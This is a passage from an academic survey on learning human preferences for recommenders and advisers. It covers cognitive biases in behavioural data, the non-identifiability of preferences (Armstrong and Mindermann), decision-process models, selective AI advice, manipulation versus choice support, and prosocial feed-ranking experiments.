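The two-self model allows for only one kind of mistake, giving in to an impulse. People's choices also depend on which option comes first, which box is already ticked and what else is on the page. A system that learns from their choices learns these influences along with their tastes, unless its user model can separate them.

### How biases enter behavioural data

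Position in a list matters partly because people have limited time and attention. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, describe a common strategy, satisficing, in which people look at options one at a time and stop at the first that seems good enough. Suppose a viewer would be happy with six of the twenty films on a list. She plays whichever of the six is highest, and a system that learns from her choice may infer that she prefers it to the other five, which she never looked at. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) notes that uneven exposure, or uneven competition between items, can change the preferences a model infers.

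Defaults affect choices because accepting them takes no effort and people may read them as recommendations. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of retirement saving. If workers save more when contributions come out of future pay rises rather than current pay, an algorithm trained on the first arrangement will infer that people like to save a lot, while one trained on the second will infer that they like to save little.

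Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Ratings also depend on the reference points people see, so if a site displays "predicted: 4 stars" before asking for a rating, the rating may partly reflect the prediction.

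Other options on the page can distort a choice too. Jameson and colleagues use three mobile internet plans as an example.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | €30 | €20 | €35 |
| Download limit | 10 GB | 6 GB | 9 GB |

Adding a plan D that costs more than plan A and offers less tends to make more people choose A, which now looks good by comparison. The logit rule can't reproduce this decoy effect with fixed utilities, because under that rule a new option always reduces the share of every existing one.

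### Behaviour as an incomplete guide to goals

Morewedge and colleagues argue that designers wrongly treat behaviour as showing both what users would rationally prefer and what is good for them. They accept that behaviour can reveal tastes a person didn't know she had, but object that it also reflects habits, temptations and prejudices she may not endorse.

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. Netflix users, for example, tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream lighter ones. A system that learns only from what they stream has no evidence that they also wanted to watch the highbrow films.

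The evidence for habit comes from an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, participants used it 22% less and reported greater well-being. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that part of the earlier use was habitual. That seems right, although a month away may also have taught people about alternatives they hadn't considered. Participants resumed most of their earlier use, so the experiment doesn't show that they used Facebook mainly out of habit.

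An audit of Facebook found that recommendations learned from what people consumed in their news feeds showed more bias against out-groups than recommendations learned from whom they had befriended. One explanation, from a research summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, is that stereotypes and gut reactions work quickly, so they influence automatic choices more than considered ones. An algorithm trained on automatic choices can then be more biased than its users mean to be. However, automatic behaviour may not explain the whole gap between the two algorithms, because scrolling and befriending differ in other ways too. For instance, people mostly befriend those they have met.

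Watching behaviour for longer can correct some of these errors. *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (Morewedge, 2024) gives the example of an experiment in which Meta sent Facebook users only their most relevant notifications. Visits fell at first, then recovered and grew. A short test would have made the change look like a failure, though the later growth in visits doesn't prove that users benefited.

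### Preferences constructed during the interaction

Jameson and colleagues doubt that a fixed preference always lies underneath these effects, although calling them "biases" suggests that one does. In their view, people often come to a choice without settled criteria and develop them while choosing. *Towards psychology-aware preference construction in recommender systems* (2021) likewise holds that people construct preferences during the recommendation process, under the influence of personality, emotion and cognitive biases.

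In one study that Jameson and colleagues describe, researchers asked people about some attributes of tents, such as durability or weight, before they chose one. Those attributes then mattered more in people's choices. In another, pictures in the background of an online shop's pages, such as clouds or coins, influenced what people chose, and only about 14% of them acknowledged that the background might have done so. A decision aid that asks a patient about pain relief may therefore increase how much pain relief matters to the patient, which is what the aid is meant to measure.

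Jameson and colleagues explain ratings in a similar way. A person asked to rate a film recalls a few things about it, perhaps a scene she liked and a friend's opinion, and sums them up in a number. On another day she recalls different things. Jameson and colleagues compare ratings to photographs of a building from different angles, none of which shows its "true appearance". On this view, averaging many ratings doesn't remove noise around a true value, because there is no such value.

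A designer can still decide which perspective matters. If the aim is to suggest meals people will enjoy as they finish eating, ratings collected right after a meal are more useful than ratings collected the next day. One study found that the longer people waited to rate a film, the closer their ratings came to the middle of the scale.

Preferences can't be wholly improvised, though. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do, which would be surprising if people made up each evaluation from scratch. People probably have fairly stable tastes in familiar areas and construct more of their preferences in unfamiliar ones, such as when buying a first tent.

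### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Even if a person's preferences are stable, her behaviour doesn't reveal them unless we know how she turns them into choices. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms often predict something other than what their designers want them to predict. For example, an algorithm that replaces a radiologist predicts the diagnosis a radiologist would make in the moment, but its designers want the judgment the radiologist would reach on reflection.

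Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how severe this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if applying p to R produces exactly that behaviour.

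Consider a viewer who always plays a thriller when she could play a documentary. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Explanation | Value of thriller | Value of documentary | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2 | 1 | Picks the highest value |
| Anti-rational | −2 | −1 | Picks the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Plays the thriller whatever the values |

The rational viewer maximises reward R and the anti-rational viewer minimises reward −R, so they behave identically. A recommender designed to please them both would offer thrillers to the rational viewer and hide them from the anti-rational one.

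The same thing happens with a viewer who picks the thriller 73% of the time. A more general logit rule includes a number β for how reliably she picks the better option:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(a) − u(b))))

The probability is 73% whether β and the utility gap are both 1 or both −1. Standard software assumes that β is positive rather than inferring this from the log.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this, because it is compatible with every reward function. More data can't help, because they assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

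A system that doesn't know what someone wants can make a very bad choice. Suppose it must play one of two programmes, each worth between −1 and 1 to the viewer. If it picks one, she may hate that programme and love the other, and the regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is then 1. No strategy can guarantee less than half the largest possible regret, a result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work.

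When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any compatible pair reproduces the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The indifferent explanation needs little more than that program and a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as possible. The anti-rational explanation is only slightly longer than the rational one. A realistic account would have to include details such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore favours ones that are useless for giving advice.

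This last step is weaker than the rest because Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, though they offer several arguments that a realistic account must be more complex. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that no one believes in viewers who unerringly choose what they hate. They argue that people must therefore share assumptions about each other that didn't come from observing behaviour, and they call these normative assumptions. A designer who rules out the absurd cases still can't always tell habit from real liking, because both can leave the same viewing log.

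### Assumptions and data that can break the tie

The weakest useful assumption is that people get what they want more often than not, which makes β positive. This rules out the anti-rational viewer but can't separate taste from habit. A stronger approach is to name particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that estimates a person's preferences together with their short-sighted planning and their tendency to give too much weight to the near future. A poor list of biases limits how accurate such estimates can be.

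Experiments can measure a bias by changing something that shouldn't matter. Suppose an employer enrols half of its new staff in a pension plan by default and asks the other half to sign up. In the first group 80% stay in, and in the second 40% join. If nobody deliberately defies the default, then 40% of staff would join under either arrangement, 20% would stay out under either, and 40% would follow the default. The experiment measures how strong the default is, but not whether the 40% who follow it would be better off saving.

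*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) similarly proves that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another, no matter how long a system watches. The system can tell such users apart in a limited number of trials by making small, deliberately designed interventions, even under a gentler protocol that never overrides the user's choices. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the proof distinguishes between specified types of user, while the theorem allows any planner.

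Evidence about how someone decides can also help show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. Both explanations fit her call, although the goals are opposites. If we could see whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob, we could tell which goal she had, though we would still be assuming that we understood what her thoughts meant.

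*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) compares what common policies assume about people's errors. It defines an error as the difference between what a person chooses and what she would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Leaving people alone assumes errors are about zero. A nudge towards saving assumes that all, or at least most, people err in the same direction. A standard recommender assumes that errors average out to zero. None of these allows for one worker who saves too little and another who is about to be evicted and saves too much.

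One proposed test of whether someone has reached her considered choice is to give a small random sample of users new information or a different framing and see whether they change their minds. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect. A compulsive gambler may want the next bet however anyone describes it, so a stable choice is better evidence that someone isn't confused than that she isn't acting compulsively.

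### Modelling the rules people use

Another approach is to describe the decision process itself. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant judged three pairs of patients and explained their choices.

Many participants used simple rules. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a parent of two had no priority over a parent of one. Others ignored small differences, such as two extra years on the waiting list, or counted waiting time only after about five years, when they thought dialysis became more dangerous. When a choice was hard, some decided by the single most important feature and others gave each patient points. Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, and some gave a feature more or less weight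 depending on the patient's other features.

A weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent such rules, because it counts a third dependent as much as the first. Yet many participants said that assigning weights was the strategy closest to their own, although they couldn't give exact numbers. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview and six said they were unsure, so even a model with the right kind of rules would be representing preferences that weren't settled.

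Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent these rules. The model first uses an editing rule to turn each feature of a patient into a score, for instance by ignoring the feature, applying a threshold or making each extra year count for less. It then adds up each patient's scores and applies the logit rule to the difference between the two patients' totals.

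Suppose patient A has one dependent and would gain ten years of life, while patient B has three dependents and would gain eight. If each dependent is worth 0.5 and each year 0.1, A's total is 1.5 and B's is 2.3, so the model predicts that people choose B 69% of the time. If having dependents is instead worth 1, regardless of how many, the totals are 2.0 and 1.8, and the model predicts that they choose A 55% of the time. An editing rule for one feature can also depend on another, for example by counting years gained only for patients without dependents.

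Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms. The order of the two patients must not matter. The probability of choosing A over C must follow from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Under the logit rule, if both of those probabilities are 73%, the probability of choosing A over C is 88%. The effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each one, except where the model allows features to interact.

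They tested the model on kidney judgments from the earlier study of unstable answers, with 15 participants in one part and 40 in another, and on five simulated people who followed known rules. For each person, they trained a model on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

| Model | Study one | Study two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
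| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic classifier | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the two-stage model is at most one percentage point more accurate than an ordinary logistic classifier, much less than the variation between participants. But it makes a person's rules easier to see. For a participant labelled P4, it showed that going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that years gained mattered only for patients without dependents. Its accuracy for P4 was 78%, against 76% for the logistic classifier.

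These results are some evidence that the model describes how people think, but very different models reached similar accuracy, which confirms that prediction alone can't identify the process. The simulated people are a better test because their rules are known, and the model recovered thresholds that the other models obscured. But it can't capture everything from the interviews. The fitted version scores each patient separately, so it can only approximate a rule such as "ignore a difference of two years", which depends on both patients at once. It also requires that order doesn't matter, so it can't represent position bias. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms partly describe how people ought to choose.

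The model also doesn't identify which rules are mistakes. One interviewee ignored the difference between one dependent and two because the suffering would be enormous either way. That may be a shortcut or a considered moral view. The data alone wouldn't justify an adviser "correcting" it by counting every dependent.

### General models of human behaviour

Some researchers now train one large model to predict human behaviour across many tasks. Binz and colleagues built the best-known example, Centaur, by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 on data from psychological experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models for those tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that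 Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data, but was somewhat less interpretable.

Pirolli objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. Its predictions of behaviour also leave a lot unexplained. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that its average error on a well-known learning task is 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. That corresponds to a probability of about 60% for a typical human choice, compared with 50% for guessing between two options.

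Models that people can read may be more promising for advice. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes a theory of people's choices as a short computer program. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by hand. A designer could inspect such a program and decide which steps to treat as errors.

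A general model could help an adviser predict how people will react to a layout or an explanation. But predicting a choice more accurately doesn't establish whether it reflects what the person wants or a mistake. Ludwig and colleagues warn that an algorithm that predicts people's mistakes more accurately may amplify them.

### Supporting the way people choose

An adviser can use a model of decision-making to help with the process of deciding as well as to guess the answer. Jameson and colleagues describe six patterns of choice, abbreviated ASPECT, and illustrate them with a tourist buying a French dictionary for her phone.

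| Pattern | What the tourist does | How a system could help |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-based | Compares price, size and ease of use | Suggest how many entries she needs |
| Socially based | Looks at what other people use | Show the choices of people she wants to resemble |
| Policy-based | Follows a rule, such as always buying Oxford | Suggest a rule or apply hers automatically |
| Experience-based | Buys from a publisher she liked before | Remind her how earlier purchases turned out |
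| Consequence-based | Imagines what each purchase would lead to | Warn her about a large download |
| Trial and error | Tries a free dictionary first | Suggest what to try next and what to notice |

A companion list, ARCADE, covers six kinds of help: providing access to information, representing the options clearly, combining and computing, advising on how to choose, improving the design of the options, and evaluating on the chooser's behalf. Recommenders specialise in evaluation, but the other kinds can matter as much. A system could avoid the decoy effect by leaving out an option like plan D, or it could shorten the list. In one experiment, people were as satisfied choosing from five recommendations as from twenty, because the longer list was more appealing but harder to choose from.

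In 2015, Jameson and colleagues found it hard to name a recommender that advised people on how to choose. Language models can now give such advice easily. Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a problem in which a company has spent most of its budget on a plane and then learns that a rival has built a better one. In the original study, 85% of students said they would spend the rest of the money, although most would not when the question left out the earlier spending. GPT-4o advised ignoring the money already spent. The demonstration doesn't show how many students would have taken that advice.

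### Nudges and training

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Some nudges, such as defaults, exploit fast thinking, while others, such as nutrition labels, prompt people to think more carefully. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an AI adviser could switch between the two kinds by changing when it gives its recommendation.

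If an advisory system gives its recommendation at once, anchoring makes the person likely to accept it. If it waits until she has made an initial decision, a conflicting recommendation gives her a reason to reconsider. It can also ask whether she wants a recommendation, which prompts her to consider how confident she is. Ganapini and colleagues would show the recommendation at once only when the system is highly confident and has a better record than people on similar problems. In other cases they would give more weight to the person's agency and learning. They present no experimental results for this proposal, and it depends on the system's confidence being justified.

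Clearer information can substantially change what people do. In New York City, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. When researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points in one analysis, according to Ludwig and colleagues. Many people apparently missed court because they were confused, but a system that learned from their behaviour would have inferred that they didn't want to go.

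Where people's needs differ, tailored advice has an advantage over a default. In a programme called Save More Tomorrow, 286 of 315 employees wanted to discuss retirement saving individually with an adviser. Among those who met the adviser, 28% increased their contributions immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. Ludwig and colleagues stress that higher savings don't prove that people were better off, because someone may save more by running up credit card debt.

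Training tries to improve the person's own decisions instead of changing each choice. In two randomised trials in Chicago, a programme in which young men met weekly to discuss their snap judgments reduced arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%. A related programme for police officers included a simulator that put them in ambiguous situations and gave feedback on their decisions. In a randomised trial with 2,070 officers, the programme cut non-lethal use of force and discretionary arrests for minor offences by 23% each. Few studies of recommenders have found effects this large on real behaviour. The police trial tested the whole programme, so the simulator's own contribution isn't clear.

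### Advisers that predict whether people will listen

Good advice doesn't help a person who rejects it, and it may take up her time. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) consider experts, such as radiologists, who make an initial decision before they see an AI system's recommendation. The system estimates how likely the expert is to be right, how likely she is to accept contrary advice given her confidence and its own, and how burdensome a disagreement would be. If the advice isn't worth that burden, the system withholds it.

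For a yes-or-no decision on which the two disagree, a simplified version of the calculation is

value of advice = P(she accepts) × (P(AI is right) − P(she is right)) − cost of disagreement

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being right, the expert has a 20% chance, and the burden of reconsidering is equivalent to losing 0.1 of a correct decision. If she accepts such advice half the time, its value is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.2, so the system should offer it. If she accepts it only 10% of the time, the value is −0.04, so the system should withhold it even though it is probably right.

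Because of this, a less accurate system may be a better adviser than the most accurate one if it is strong where the expert is weak. In tests that combined real data with simulated human behaviour, the selective advisers of Wolczynski and colleagues added more value than the alternatives and avoided making experts' decisions worse. Real experts may be harder to predict, especially if they learn to infer something from the absence of advice. In a medical setting, withholding advice about a probable error would also need a justification beyond average cost.

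### When support becomes manipulation

A system that can predict when someone will accept advice could also use this knowledge to manipulate them, for example by overstating its confidence, adding a decoy option or showing its recommendation before they have had time to think. Jameson and colleagues distinguish choice support, which aims at choices people will be satisfied with in retrospect, from persuasion, which aims at a choice the designer wants. Choice support can therefore succeed even when the user rejects the system's recommendation, as long as they are happy with what they choose instead.

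Under Armstrong and Mindermann's formal criterion, a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. A purchase alone doesn't show whether an advertisement informed her and helped her get what she wanted, or manipulated her into buying something she had little reason to want.

The criterion has two problems, which they acknowledge. It needs the true reward function, which behaviour can't identify, so someone could defend a manipulative system by claiming that its victim wanted the product all along. It also has no neutral starting point, so failing to make an imperfect person fully rational counts as overriding her, and taking control of her decisions could count as an improvement. Their formalism doesn't yet include self-determination.

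So a standard for manipulation has to cover the means as well as the result. Jameson and colleagues provide part of one. They say that a system should give a realistic impression of its own reliability, and should not present an argument as the reason for a recommendation if it wasn't. Ganapini and colleagues add that people must be able to opt out fairly easily, and that designers should take particular care with children. A pension default could meet these conditions if the employer explains it and workers can leave with one click, but it would fail them if the way to opt out were hidden, even for a worker who ought to save more.

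## Principles and social norms as objectives

The methods in the previous sections take their standard from the user's clicks, her answers or a model of what she wants on reflection, and they largely ignore effects on other people. If a post makes its readers despise the voters of another party, each reader may be glad to have seen it, even though it harms colleagues, neighbours and elections. To make a feed account for that harm, a designer needs a normative principle, a standard that holds whatever the individual user chooses. Doctors already work under such principles, and software that advises them has to represent those principles somehow.

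### From a principle to a number

Computers cannot sort posts directly by a quality such as "constructive debate", so designers first choose a principle and decide what it means. Then they pick something measurable to stand for it, and label examples or prompt a language model so that software can recognise it. Finally, they add the resulting number to the ranking score or remove posts that fall below a threshold. Some of the principle's meaning can be lost at each step.

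An adviser's recommendations can depend on how it interprets a value. Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, distinguishes general values from norms, which are specific interpretations of them. For example, the value of fairness could be interpreted as the norm "equal access to resources" or the norm "equal opportunities". An adviser helping a company allocate training places would spread them evenly under the first norm, but might suggest an open competition under the second.

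The choice of measure narrows the principle further. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues report that Twitter once tried to measure "healthy conversation" through shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, breaks a similar ideal into attributes of single comments, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Variety can only be measured across a whole conversation, so optimizing for the two definitions would favor different feeds.

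Labelling also introduces errors. Jigsaw trained its classifiers on people's ratings of online comments. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used these classifiers in a large experiment but had to discard several. The classifier for nuance mostly picked out long comments, so a feed that used it would have promoted length instead. The classifiers for profanity and flirtation flagged too many constructive comments.

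A designer can skip the labelling and use a language model instead. One ranking algorithm in the same experiment was meant to favour political posts that both Republicans and Democrats approve of. It used GPT-4o-mini to score, from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average member of each party would find a post, and accepted posts that scored at least 3 for both. The algorithm therefore relied on the model's guesses about two imaginary readers, which the team didn't systematically validate.

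The team checked the classifier that decided which posts were political. It was right 89.3% of the time, but this overstates how well it identified political posts, because most posts aren't political. Its F1 score, which ignores correctly rejected posts, was 0.73, or about 11 mistakes for every 15 political posts it correctly found.

The last step is to combine the numbers. One of the rankers in the experiment ordered posts by

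score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "bridging" averages attributes such as compassion, "persuasion" covers rhetoric such as moral outrage, and "toxicity" covers insults and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a nurse writes a moving, angry post about a hospital closure, with invented scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. Her total is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.35. A polite question about parking, with scores of 0.4, 0 and 0, gets 0.40 and ranks above it. If the two penalties had a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the nurse's post would score 0.42 and come first. The formula also treats outrage at a real injustice just like outrage that somebody has manufactured for attention.

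### Advisers that weigh medical duties

Medical ethics is a convenient field for using principles as objectives because its principles are already explicit. Many ethicists work with duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to benefit the patient and to avoid harm. These duties often conflict, and no textbook gives their relative weights.

In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, working with Chris Armen, built a prototype called MedEthEx. It learned from example cases how to settle one kind of conflict, in which a patient refuses a treatment and the care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program describes each case by whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous (two levels), how much harm accepting it would cause (three levels) and how much benefit the patient would lose (three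 levels), which gives 18 possible cases.

Ethicists supplied the right answer for a few of these cases. The program then searched for a rule that reproduced their answers, starting with a very general one and adding conditions until it gave no wrong answers. The resulting rule was to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead either to some harm or to a severe loss of benefit. Under this rule, the care worker should accept a patient's refusal of an antibiotic if it comes from a lifelong religious conviction, but should raise the matter again if the patient refuses because he wrongly believes that the drug often kills people.

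The rule contains thresholds and no weights, so no amount of benefit can override a fully autonomous refusal. A weighted sum lets a large enough benefit override one, and its weights can also be set from cases. Suppose an adviser recommends intervening when benefit × b exceeds loss of autonomy × a. Ethicists approve an intervention with a benefit of 2 and an autonomy loss of 1, so a must be less than 2b. They reject one with a benefit of 2 and a loss of 2, so a must be greater than b. These judgments don't settle the case of a new patient with a benefit of 3 and a loss of 2, where the adviser would recommend intervening only if a is below 1.5b. Either the ethicists have to judge more cases, or the adviser has to report that the answer is uncertain.

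METHAD, a more recent proof of concept by German researchers, fits its numbers to cases in roughly this way but on a larger scale. It represents a case as a network in which facts about the patient strengthen or weaken the three duties, which in turn strengthen or weaken the recommendation to treat. A search procedure tries many sets of link strengths, keeps the ones whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' judgments, and recombines them.

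Both systems make ethicists' judgments explicit and consistent, which is useful if different wards treat similar refusals differently. Their advice can't be better than the ethicists' judgments of the cases. The care worker must still decide whether a frightened patient's refusal is "fully autonomous", which takes more skill than applying the rule afterwards, and the program accepts whatever level of autonomy the care worker enters.

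Kennedy proposes an adviser that relies less on such numbers. It lists arguments for and against each option, and may add up their weights or let a single argument rule an option out. The user can also propose an option, which the adviser checks against a set of norms, asking questions about what the user may have overlooked. For example, it might ask a manager who plans to monitor staff how the plan fits the organisation's promise to respect employees. This approach suits an advisory role well because the person still makes the judgement, but it is a research plan and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

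### Theories of democracy as diversity measures

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues list values that a news recommender might support, including informedness, participation, deliberation and tolerance. They take the list from the legal scholar Natali Helberger, who argues that the right kind of diversity depends on one's theory of democracy.

Liberal theorists think people should be free to pursue their own interests, so a recommender succeeds if it fits the reader's tastes. Participatory theorists want citizens to see the range of opinion in society. Deliberative theorists want citizens to weigh competing arguments on equal terms, preferably calmly. Critical theorists want the news to include people whom the mainstream ignores, even if those people are angry.

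Sanne Vrijenhoek, Helberger and others turned these theories into measures that compare a list of recommended articles with a target. A simplified version is

distance from target = ½ × Σ |share in the feed − share in the target|

Suppose three parties hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the seats in parliament. A feed that mentions them in those proportions has a distance of 0 from a participatory target based on seats, but about 0.27 from a deliberative target that gives each party a third. For a feed that mentions all three equally, the two distances are swapped. The researchers' own measures use a more elaborate distance and give more weight to articles near the top, which readers are more likely to see.

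Tone and sources also matter. Here are four imaginary articles about a plan to demolish a housing estate, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Article | Balance of views | Emotional tone | Marginalised voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the council debate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Interviews with tenants and planners | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tenant's furious open letter | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Developer's profit forecast | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

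A crude deliberative score, calculated as balance minus emotion, ranks the council report first with 0.7 and the open letter last with −0.8. A crude critical score, calculated as marginalised voices plus emotion, ranks the letter first with 1.8 and the council report third with 0.3. Better language models could make the numbers in the table more accurate, but an editor would still have to choose which formula to use.

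Publishers often settle for a simpler measure. One Dutch news company changed its recommender to increase coverage, which it defined as the proportion of articles that the system recommends to at least one reader. Coverage is easy to calculate, and increasing it gives obscure articles a chance of being seen. But a site could have full coverage even if each reader saw only one point of view.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

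A principle may pass through all these steps and still have no effect on the feed's users. Stray, Baker and colleagues tested for such effects on real platforms, using five ranking algorithms. Three came from a competition in which researchers submitted algorithms that might have "prosocial" effects and a panel of academic judges assessed them. The team chose the other two, which use Jigsaw's classifiers and which Jigsaw partly funded.

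The experiment included 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to the researchers' server. The server returned unaltered feeds to the control group and altered feeds to everyone else, with the same half-second delay for both so that slower loading couldn't explain any difference.

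| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with attributes such as compassion and curiosity | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Lower, but not statistically significant |
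| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a model predicted both parties would value | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

The main outcome was affective polarisation, which means liking one's own party and disliking the other. Participants rated their warmth towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees and said how comfortable they would be having friends from each. The researchers compared changes in these answers between the treated groups and the control group.

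Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would be a drop from 50 to 48.5 for someone who had rated them 75 and 25. The change is small, but it equals roughly two and a half years of the trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades.

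Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 (about 19 seconds) on X. The team doesn't know why the platforms differed. The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", is fair for X, but Facebook would have lost a little engagement. The finding still undermines the assumption that any departure from a platform's own ranking must reduce the time users spend there.

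Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content they considered bad for the world. The index of these answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall, while the algorithm that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones had no significant effect on it. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's plain-language summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the researchers did too little user testing, or that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

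They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy between the parties or support for partisan violence. The result for news knowledge is odd, since Add News was designed to inform people about the news. But the only test of news knowledge asked people which of five recent headlines were true, so it might have missed other things they had learned.

The polarisation result is more credible because the team registered its plan in advance and all five algorithms had effects in the same direction. But the plan had ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would still pass the usual 5% threshold in about 40% of such experiments. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. The sample also leaned towards the Democrats.

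The gap shrank partly because people felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The index counts both changes equally, though a designer who hoped for mutual understanding might welcome only the first. General trust in other people also rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which is more reassuring.

Stray, Baker and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm, partly because the platform could also alter feeds on phones, which they couldn't. Less polarised people also tend to share less polarising posts, and journalists and politicians might change what they write once calmer posts reached more people. This is plausible, but writers could also learn to phrase posts so that a classifier rates them as compassionate, much as people on X learned to write posts that draw replies.

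### Shorter tests and rival principles

Earlier experiments run with Meta around the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation. They gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None selected posts for how they treat the other side, which may explain the difference.

Piccardi and colleagues did select posts that way. Their browser extension moved posts with polarising content further down participants' feeds on X, and Stray, Baker and colleagues report that the thermometer gap had shrunk by 2.1 degrees after ten days. Six months of treatment in the later experiment therefore had no larger an effect than ten days in the earlier one. The experiments used different algorithms and platforms, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the effect can last while the treatment continues and gives no sign that it grows over time.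 One-off treatments, such as a video or a quiz, reduce the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but there are serious doubts about how long the reduction lasts.

Social norms are people's shared sense of what is normal or acceptable. If the angriest users fill the feed, everyone else may conclude that anger is normal in political discussion. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), by Brady and colleagues, reports an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower and constructive posts higher.

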